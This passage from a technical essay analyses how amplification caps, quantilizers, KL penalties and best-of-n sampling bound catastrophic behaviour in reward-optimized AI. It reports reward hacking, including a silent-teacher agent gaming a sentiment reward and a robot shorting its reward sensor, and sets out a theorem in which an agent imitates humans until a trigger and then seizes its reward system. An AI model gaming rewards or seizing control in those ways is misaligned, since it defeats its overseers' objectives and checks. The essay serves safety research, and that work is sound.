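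*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* avoids this drawback by not using a base policy. When its agent has a surprising new experience, it forecasts what it would learn with and without that experience, and discards the experience if including it would lead to a policy that scores worse by the agent's current estimates. In seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. The guarantee concerns average reward and depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates, so it does not bound the probability of a catastrophic event.

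### Capping how often each state occurs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a compromise between per-step and whole-sequence caps. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves among a finite number of states and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Kosoy assumes that each state carries a hidden penalty, which is never negative, and that the base policy's average penalty over time is at most η. The average gives later moments less weight. The policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximizes

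average proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of state frequencies).

The ratio compares how often the agent is in a state with how often the base is in it. This is the amplification cap applied to situations instead of actions. Kosoy proved that the best policy needs only the current state and the time as inputs, and only the state under a standard form of discounting. An algorithm can compute this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Like a quantilizer, the policy may have to choose at random.

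For the trader, the state might be the number of shares it holds, which has about two million possible values. Capping how often each value occurs would prevent the drift to 20,000 shares. It might not prevent the hidden program, because a program with similar numbers of 0s and 1s throughout would keep the holdings in their usual range. To detect the program, the state would have to include the whole file. There are more than 2^1,000,000 possible files, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number would be too slow to use. Kosoy's result also assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and that the agent can observe the state. The guarantee gives less weight to later moments, so a catastrophe near the end of a long run may hardly affect it.

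Laidlaw and colleagues tested a related penalty, based on the average ratio of state frequencies instead of the largest. An average protects less against rare events. If the ratio averages A over the agent's own visits, and the base spends a fraction p of its time in catastrophic states, the agent can spend up to a fraction √(Ap) of its time in them. With A = 100 and p = 10⁻⁸, that limit is one part in a thousand, whereas capping the largest ratio at 100 would lower it to one part in a million.

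At the best strength tested, how much performance these penalties preserved varied widely between simulators. In the insulin simulator, the best penalty on visited states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true objective did. In a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets lockdown rules, the best penalty on visited states achieved only about 21%. Penalties on action probabilities achieved essentially nothing in either simulator, but in the traffic simulator they did almost as well as penalties on states. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that sends a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to diverge once developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

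### Choosing a place to stay

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, quantilized over states directly. They studied agents that see a false reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks a random state whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays.

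The result depends on four assumptions:

- Only a limited number of states show a false reward.
- The agent can always get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state it likes.
- States with a high true reward are plentiful. For example, at least half of all states have a true reward of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can miss nearly all of the achievable reward. The event bound explains the difference. The best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3.2% of states exceed it, so the agent is at most 32 times as likely to choose a given state as it would be if it picked at random from all states. Its chance of settling in a corrupt state is therefore at most 32 × 0.1%, or 3.2%. Otherwise,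 its true reward is at least 0.97.

In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by standing still. Extending the method to these tasks by choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail. If there are thousands of ways to reach the shower, thousands of high-scoring policies lead there, and a random choice will probably pick one of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore select policies that earn their reward in separate groups of states, and choose each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its group. This gives a guarantee under weaker assumptions, but the guarantee is much poorer if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. They say the general agent is impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

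The simple agent was tested on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed the maximum reward but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because a single random choice determined where the agent stayed.

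None of this transfers easily to catastrophes. The agent has to visit every state before it chooses, including the worst ones. The theorem assumes that the agent can always leave, but a catastrophe is usually a state that nobody can leave. The method protects against wasting a long future on a false reward, but its exploration phase would cause the events that the event bound is supposed to limit.

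### Many copies acting alike

A company might deploy a thousand copies of a trading agent, each of which makes one trade. Suppose every copy sells with probability one half, like the coin, so the cap for each copy is 1. If the copies all use the same random seed, they all sell together half the time. A thousand independent coins would do so with probability 1/2^1,000, so the ratio for the group is 2^999, even though each copy on its own matches the base. If a thousand simultaneous sales would crash the market, the caps on individual copies give no protection. Human traders react to the same news, so sales in a realistic base would be correlated and the ratio would be smaller.

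Giving each copy its own source of randomness solves the problem when the cap is exactly 1. With a higher cap, the copies can still favor the same trade because they share a proxy. A million copies that each sell with probability 51% will together sell about 20,000 more shares than they buy, just as one copy would over a million minutes.

Harm that a single copy causes by itself is easier to limit, because the bound of mNε still applies however closely the copies' choices are correlated, with N as the total number of decisions by all copies. For harm that depends on the copies' combined actions, the cap has to cover the copies jointly. Some central process would have to choose or check their actions together, because one copy's trades don't show how far the group has moved from the base.

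## A chatbot kept close to its base model by a KL penalty

Developers who want a chatbot to stay close to its base model usually penalize KL divergence instead of capping how much more likely each reply can become. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare event becomes millions of times more likely. A KL penalty therefore limits how often catastrophes happen much less than an amplification cap does.

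### The penalty and what it is for

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a language model that writes fluent replies and ask people which of two replies they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The score is the proxy objective, and the starting model supplies the base distribution.

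The KL divergence of the chatbot's policy π from the base distribution b is

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/b(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible replies a. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% makes nearly every reply it can send 100 times as likely, so its divergence is about ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy that makes one reply 100 times as likely, but still sends it only 1% of the time, pays about 0.046 nats for it.

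Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the training objective as

average reward − β × KL(π‖b).

The number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. The higher it is, the more reward the chatbot must gain to justify moving away from that model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy would send only the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want. So the penalty also keeps the chatbot's writing varied. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), its main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the chatbot close to the kind of text on which developers trained that model.

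### Large losses at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail at this purpose when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the rewards for the base model's replies are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average reward above the target. If errors in the reward model create the heavy tail, this policy may be no more useful than the base model.

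The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold t and a number c, then raises the total probability of replies with rewards above t to c/t and lowers the probability of all other replies, keeping the proportions within each group the same. Each reply above the threshold has a reward greater than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the base model is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. As t grows, this logarithm grows too, but under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen with a light tail, where a small enough KL divergence keeps the average reward close to that of the base model.

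The same construction works for losses, since it doesn't depend on whether large values are good. Suppose the base model's replies cause a loss greater than t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. The average loss is then 2. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a loss above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. Losses above that threshold average two million, so they add 200 to the expected loss, which rises from 2 to about 200. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0017 nats.

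A more extreme policy has an even smaller KL divergence. If it raises the probability of a loss above 10¹² from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the expected loss is about two million and the KL divergence is about 0.00004 nats. No KL limit above zero, however small, bounds the expected loss.

If a catastrophe is a loss above one million, the policy with an expected loss of 200 causes one per 10,000 replies, and the policy with an expected loss of two million causes one per million. So the probability of catastrophe can stay low while the expected loss grows without limit, as argued in the reply to the original objection. But one in 10,000 is 10⁸ times the base rate, and at that rate a chatbot that answers millions of people a day would cause hundreds of catastrophes a day. An amplification cap of 100 would have kept the probability at or below 10⁻¹⁰ and the expected loss at or below 20, the average of the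 worst 1% of the base model's losses.

The construction shows that harmful policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find one, which would require the reward model to score harmful replies higher than harmless ones. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together than to follow the low-KL construction. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed value, because a policy that already earns a huge reward from rare exploits may gain more by making those exploits more extreme than by writing better replies.

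### Tests of real reward models

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends partly on how heavy the tails of real reward models' scores are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences that a Llama chatbot generated. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

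Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own text. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model. Because the gain is so small for that much divergence, the search gave no sign of a dangerous tail, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

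Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty leads to ever more useful policies if the reward model's errors are both light-tailed and independent of the reply's true quality. Earlier experiments found that optimizing a learned reward too hard makes replies worse, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because the errors are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

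Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards. Ordinary reward models also seemed light-tailed to them, so they created heavy tails by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of replies but exaggerates extreme scores. They trained a small language model on the altered scores with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model, not used in training, as a stand-in for the true objective. The training score generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed.

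They found a similar pattern without altering the scores. They trained a model to attack a reward model directly with sequences of tokens, a method that can produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. With a KL penalty, an independent reward model's score rose and then fell as the attack progressed.

In both experiments, the decline disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily. This fits the theory. But they used the same value of β throughout, and a higher-order divergence is at least as large as KL for any given policy, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty. The experiments also measured average scores, not the frequency of rare disasters.

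### How often a catastrophe can happen within a KL limit

Let p be the probability that the chatbot's reply causes a catastrophe, and let D be the limit on KL divergence. To find the highest possible p, divide the replies into catastrophic and harmless ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides answers into correct and incorrect ones in the same way, and the algebra carries over:

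KL(π‖b) = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) + p × K₁ + (1 − p) × K₂.

K₁ is the KL divergence of π from b when both are restricted to catastrophic replies, and K₂ is the same for harmless replies. Neither can be negative, so

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ D.

This is the event bound for KL. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same inequality for any grouping of responses. The two sides are equal when a policy uses its entire KL limit and shifts probability between groups without changing the relative probabilities of responses within each group. Some policy reaches the highest p that the bound allows, so no better guarantee is possible from D and ε alone.

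Suppose the base model would cause a catastrophe once in a billion replies, so ε = 10⁻⁹. A KL limit of 10 nats allows p to reach about 52%. A limit of 0.1 nats still allows about 0.7%, which is seven million times the base rate. To guarantee that p is at most one in a million, the limit would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which would leave almost no room for the chatbot to improve. If instead every reply's log ratio had to be at most 10, no reply could become more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the base model, and p could be at most 0.002%.

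The difference arises because KL multiplies each log ratio by the policy's own probability. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain costs ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, so making it happen about half the time costs about half as much. In general,

p ≤ (D + 0.69)/ln(1/ε).

Under a KL limit, a safer base model therefore helps very little. With a limit of 10 nats, even a base rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ allows p to reach about 4%. Under an amplification cap, by contrast, making the base model ten times safer lowers the bound on p by a factor of ten.

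The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the Llama chatbot, but a KL divergence of 13 nats is enough to make it appear in one reply out of 100.

### Comparing the constraints

Best-of-n sampling, which sends the highest-scoring of n replies drawn from the base model, has an amplification cap of n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each reply, from which the cap follows. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than reply a, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two replies have the same score, then

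π(a) = Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

This is because the best draw scores no higher than a only if all n draws do. F and G differ by b(a). Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the nth power multiplies the difference between them by at most n, so π(a) ≤ n × b(a).

The table compares this with other constraints, again with ε = 10⁻⁹. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/b)² under the base distribution b, minus 1. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that π and b give to any one event.

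| Constraint | Highest p allowed | Example | Limit that guarantees p ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification cap m | mε | m = e¹⁰: 0.002% | m = 1,000 |
| Best of n samples | 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε | n = 22,000: 0.002% | n = 1,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence X | ε + √(Xε(1 − ε)) | X = e¹⁰ − 1: 0.5% | X = 0.001 |
| KL divergence D | The p at which the KL event bound becomes an equality | D = 10 nats: 52% | D = 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats |
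| Total variation δ | ε + δ | δ = 0.01: 1% | δ = 10⁻⁶ |

The examples for the cap, chi-squared and KL all correspond to 10 nats of Rényi divergence, with orders of infinity, 2 and 1. A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. At order 4, which Zhang and colleagues tried, 10 nats would allow p to reach about 0.03%. They also worked out which policy earns the most reward under each order above 1. It gives no probability to replies that score below some threshold, and multiplies the probability of each other reply by a power of its score's distance above the threshold. As the order rises, that power approaches zero and the multipliers become more equal, so in the limit the best policy is a quantilizer.

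Researchers often describe best-of-n sampling by its KL divergence, which understates how safe it is. Many papers gave this divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound. For n = 22,000, it comes to about 9 nats. If we knew only that a chatbot's KL divergence was at most 9 nats, we could not rule out a catastrophe in 47% of replies. If we also knew that it used best-of-n sampling with this n, we could rule out any rate above 0.002%.

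Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n sampling matched or beat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same KL divergence, and they found that fewer than 1,000 samples are enough for very good results. With n = 1,000 and a base rate of one in a billion, the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a million. However, the system has to write up to 1,000 replies for each one it sends. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the selected replies, but the cap then holds only if the imitation is exact. Even if the average error is small, the error on rare replies could be large.

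### Why a bounded reward restores a cap

The KL event bound covers every policy within the limit, including strange ones that training would never produce. The policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective is much better behaved if the reward is bounded. Korbak and colleagues give this policy as

π*(a) = b(a) × exp(r(a)/β)/Z,

where r(a) is the reward for reply a, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base distribution. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Then exp(r(a)/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no reply becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰ and the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.002%. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and there is no cap to calculate.

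Real training does not reach the exact optimum. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from π*, and a policy's shortfall on that objective is β times this divergence. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01, or 1% of the range of rewards, puts the policy 0.1 nats from the optimum. If the optimum causes a catastrophe in 0.002% of replies, the KL event bound allows this policy to cause one in about 1.8%. If we know only that the policy does no worse than the base model on the penalized objective, its KL divergence from the base could be as high as 10 nats, and the bound then allows a catastrophe in 52% of replies.

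A bounded reward gives a useful cap in theory, but developers cannot confirm that the cap holds by checking that the training objective has nearly stopped improving. They would need some check on the probability ratios of individual replies, because an average over ordinary replies can miss a large change in a rare one.

Kwa and colleagues suggest using bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent the failure they describe, but note a drawback. An agent that trades stocks should account for very large gains and losses. If developers limit its rewards to a fixed range, it may stop distinguishing a bad loss from a ruinous one.

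### What happens as optimization gets stronger

The cap of exp(1/β) weakens quickly as β falls. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies the limit as β approaches 0. In its scenario, researchers train an agent, check that its values agree closely with human values, and then let it optimize the world with steadily increasing power. One of the paper's models of optimization has the same form as π*, with optimizing power k in place of 1/β.

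Their railway example has two trains approaching a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both go straight, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent agrees with people about every setting of the switches except the crash, to which it gives a value of 1. Suppose the base distribution lets both trains go straight almost every time and crashes them once in a billion. Increasing the optimizing power then has the following effect:

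| Optimizing power k | Equivalent β | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0000003% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 33% |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 99.99% |

The crash probability is negligible over most of this range and then rises suddenly. Raising the power from 100 to 300 turns crashes from occasional to nearly certain, although the agent's own score improves by only 0.1. A quantilizer with a cap of 1,000 would crash the trains at most once in a million attempts, however much utility it assigned to the crash.

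Cross and colleagues prove that strict tests cannot exclude such agents. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, a single error is enough for an agent to bring about the worst state in the limit. In a continuous world, they allow the agent's values to differ from human values by more than a small tolerance in only a small fraction of states. However small the tolerance and the fraction are, some set of values passes the test and still leads to the worst outcome. Such values could match human values nearly everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst state. The result does not require heavy tails, since all the values lie between 0 and 1.

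An agent's objective can also include everything people care about, but with different weights. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

These proofs show that bad values exist, but not how common they are. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked values in their proof are not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also suggest quantilizers as one way to avoid the unlimited optimization that their results describe.

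### Whether current models keep the penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers train them largely on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers have come to rely less on the KL penalty for these models. DeepSeek trained R1, an influential early reasoning model, with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The objective included a KL penalty, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

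Others have dropped it entirely, for several reasons:

- *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty discourages a model from finding new ways to reason.
- The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because they could not fit the reference model into memory alongside the model they were training.
- *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary without a learned reward model to protect.
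- DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also leaves it out, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes.

The argument about learned reward models is reasonable when the concern is accuracy, since a program that checks sums is harder to fool than a learned reward model. It is weaker when the concern is catastrophe, because a program that checks whether code passes its tests does not check what else the code does.

With a pass-or-fail reward, even a tiny penalty matters in theory. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that pass. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to passing answers, so its cap approaches 1/u, the same as for a quantilizer with q = u. This guarantee disappears at β = 0 because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective then does not depend on the base model. Every policy that always passes is equally good, including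 one that always gives an answer that passes and causes a catastrophe.

Some training methods keep a KL penalty but measure it from a model other than the base model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO training collapsed when rewards were rare and there was no KL penalty, but the penalty used there was measured from a recent version of the model. The experiments in *ARMOR* (2026) reset the reference to the best model so far, and each reset allows further drift. With a limit of 0.1 nats and a base rate of one in a billion, p can reach 0.7% before a reset and about 7% after it. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

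Even a penalty relative to the original model can allow a large total divergence over a long answer. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages the penalty over the tokens in an answer, and a divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

DeepSeek has more recently used KL divergence to combine several specialist models into one. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialists by reinforcement learning, then trained a final model to match them by minimizing its KL divergence from each one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same general method. Minimizing this divergence keeps the final model close to models that have already been optimized, so it does not limit how far the final model moves from the base model.

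These reports cover only open-weight developers and research groups, so they don't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. But we can no longer assume that a current model was trained with a KL penalty. If β was zero, the training objective gives neither an amplification cap nor a KL limit, so anyone who wants to know how often the model causes serious harm has to measure it directly.

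## A teacher imitated from data

Nobody can write down the probability with which a person would choose each possible action, so developers train a model to predict what people do and use its predictions as the base distribution. The ε in the event bound is then the model's rate of catastrophe, which can be far higher than that of the *trusted policy*, the people it imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimizer can stay close to the model while moving far from the trusted policy.

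### The silent teacher

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A small separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent's reward was the total score over a 256-token conversation. Good teachers tend to have cheerful students, so the total score is a plausible proxy objective.

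The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the scoring model rated as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so more of them fit in a conversation. If a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 8, a conversation has room for 5 normal replies, which score at most 5 points in total, or 32 empty ones, which score 16.

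A KL limit was supposed to prevent this. The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per nat, but found no strength that worked. Either the penalty became too small to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or it was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, an approach they consider more robust than industry practice. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

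With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish silence. Staying silent then used almost none, because Mixtral predicts that a conversation of blank lines will continue with more blank lines. The agent also used some of the budget on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing or for guaranteeing empty replies, but the agent still used nearly all of it on the same switch to silence, with moderate success.

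Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget fixed halved the KL divergence allowed per token. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A developer who checked only the average per token would have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to normal.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better teacher in each. It also chose the more complex or unpredictable one:

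| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error were between about 2 and 5 percentage points. So optimization made the teaching worse, and a larger budget made it even worse. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, because a teacher who responds to "I didn't want to bother you" with silence would seem condescending but wouldn't hurt anyone.

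### Was the silence Mixtral's or the humans'?

If an agent always fell silent while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, the KL event bound would imply that Mixtral falls silent in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that real teachers in Mixtral's training data do so that often. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

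I find this plausible but not established. Nobody counted silent teachers in the data, and blank lines after "Teacher:" and "Student:" may be more common in text than silence is in conversation, for example because worksheets leave them for pupils to fill in. The figure of 22,000 also holds only if the agent is silent every time, and the 10-nat agents were not. If an agent is silent in half of its conversations, the human rate of silence would have to be below about one in two billion to guarantee a divergence of more than 10 nats.

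The logical point does not depend on the experiment. Closeness to an imitator does not imply closeness to the human, even if the imitator is close to the human too. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines. Let c be any number between 0 and 1:

1. Suppose the human never takes some action, while the imitator and the constrained policy each take it with probability c/2. Then KL(policy‖imitator) is 0, and KL(human‖imitator) is −ln(1 − c/2), which is less than c.
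2. KL(policy‖human) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the human never does.

Training an imitator makes KL(human‖imitator) small. This heavily penalizes an imitator that gives too little probability to what people do, but barely penalizes one that gives a little probability to what they never do. Suppose people never cause a certain catastrophe and the imitator would cause it once in a million decisions. KL(human‖imitator) is then about a millionth of a nat, too small to show up in any ordinary measure of accuracy. An amplification cap or a KL limit measured from the human would rule the catastrophe out, because the human's rate is zero. Measured from the imitator, a cap of 100 would allow a policy to cause it once in 10,000 decisions, and a KL limit of 10 nats would allow a policy to cause it 76% of the time.

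### How the optimizer finds the gap

Cohen and colleagues expect these errors to be systematic, for four reasons:

1. In a new situation, past data does not settle what a human would do. A careful imitator therefore gives some probability to actions that no human would take.
2. Among the explanations that fit the data, a careful imitator gives more weight to simple ones, so simple behaviour gets more of this probability.
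3. Maximizing a score is simple to describe. "Do whatever raises this number most" is a short instruction, even if following it requires elaborate plans.
4. An optimizer looks for high-scoring behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out, and makes it much more likely.

The silent teacher illustrates every step except the third. Silence is simple and probably earned close to the maximum reward, but its simplicity did not result from maximizing reward.

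Theorem 1 makes the argument precise for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computable way of predicting the data and gives each program a starting weight of 2^−length, with length in bits. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that specifies x. Let ξ be the imitator, U the reward function, and E an event that happens for the first time at time t. For any reward target v below the best that ξ predicts is achievable, some policy π has an expected reward above v and satisfies

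KL(π‖ξ) < Δ × ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d.

Here ξ(history) is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through plans. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life, not a single step. (The published statement divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, but the proof gives this tighter limit.)

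The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and then follows a policy that earns more than v. Writing the twin takes at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so data before then can't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the twins therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator then gives any series of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, so the log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ bits.

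Δ does not depend on how safe the human is. If the only way to get nearly the maximum reward is to seize control of the reward system, the theorem implies that a policy that does so is within the KL budget, even if no human would ever do it. The agent can also imitate the human until something new happens, using none of that budget before then.

A budget of 20 nats corresponds to a Δ of only 29 bits, which seems too short for a program that searches through plans. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would require a budget of about 693 nats. That is far more than the teacher had, but an agent allowed 0.001 nats per token would have that much after 693,000 tokens. An amplification cap on the whole sequence would be much more protective. With a cap of 100, the twins' share would rise from 2^−1,000 to only 100 × 2^−1,000, or about 10^−299. But 2^−Δ is only a minimum, and a real imitator may give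 the bad behaviour much more probability.

Total variation would be a worse constraint than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of the human.

### Why more data helps so slowly

More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the theorem concerns the first time something new happens. As the record grows, the simplest events are no longer new, so K(E) has to rise. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

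The passage of time alone shows why, because reaching a particular step number is an event and some large numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose the imitator has learned from k steps and the agent will run for at least k more. Some power of two lies between k and 2k, and its exponent is enough to describe it. The exponent is 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Stating 40 takes about one more bit than stating 20, so a million times as much data raises this part of the limit by about 0.7 nats. The term containing ξ(history) can grow faster, because a longer history is less probable, but this adds only about 20 bits over the same range.

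The proof allows for an agent that behaves well for a billion steps and then changes its behavior because the step number is round. That trigger sounds artificial, and a real agent would more likely respond to an event that affects what it can do. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

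### Whether real networks behave this way

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real language models do not run Solomonoff induction, but argue that it is a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who are building ever more careful predictors. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. The experiment shows that Mixtral gives a usable amount of probability to one simple and unhelpful pattern, but not that it gives any meaningful probability to "imitate people until E, then maximize reward".

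One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, questioned whether imitation is less reliable than reward prediction. The reader argued that if an agent can work out what will be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be. Another reader replied that rewards generalize further than behaviour, because people can recognize that curing malaria is good even if they would never have thought of the steps involved. I think the reply is right for the tasks where people most want optimization, because humans don't already know how to do them.

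The discussion also compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The suggested defence was to check that a reply looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary of the silent conversations would look strange. A comment in another forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that token-level checks may be insufficient because the penalty keeps sentences natural, but a model can still write natural paragraphs that lead to blatant exploitation of its reward.

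Imitation looks much safer without an optimizer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI system that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation. One objection is that nobody has ever had the opportunity, so the data cannot show what a person would do with it. But a pure imitator has an amplification cap of 1, so a small error in its predictions remains small. The 2024 theorem covers the case where an optimizer multiplies that error, so the two papers are compatible.

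### An imitator that asks for help

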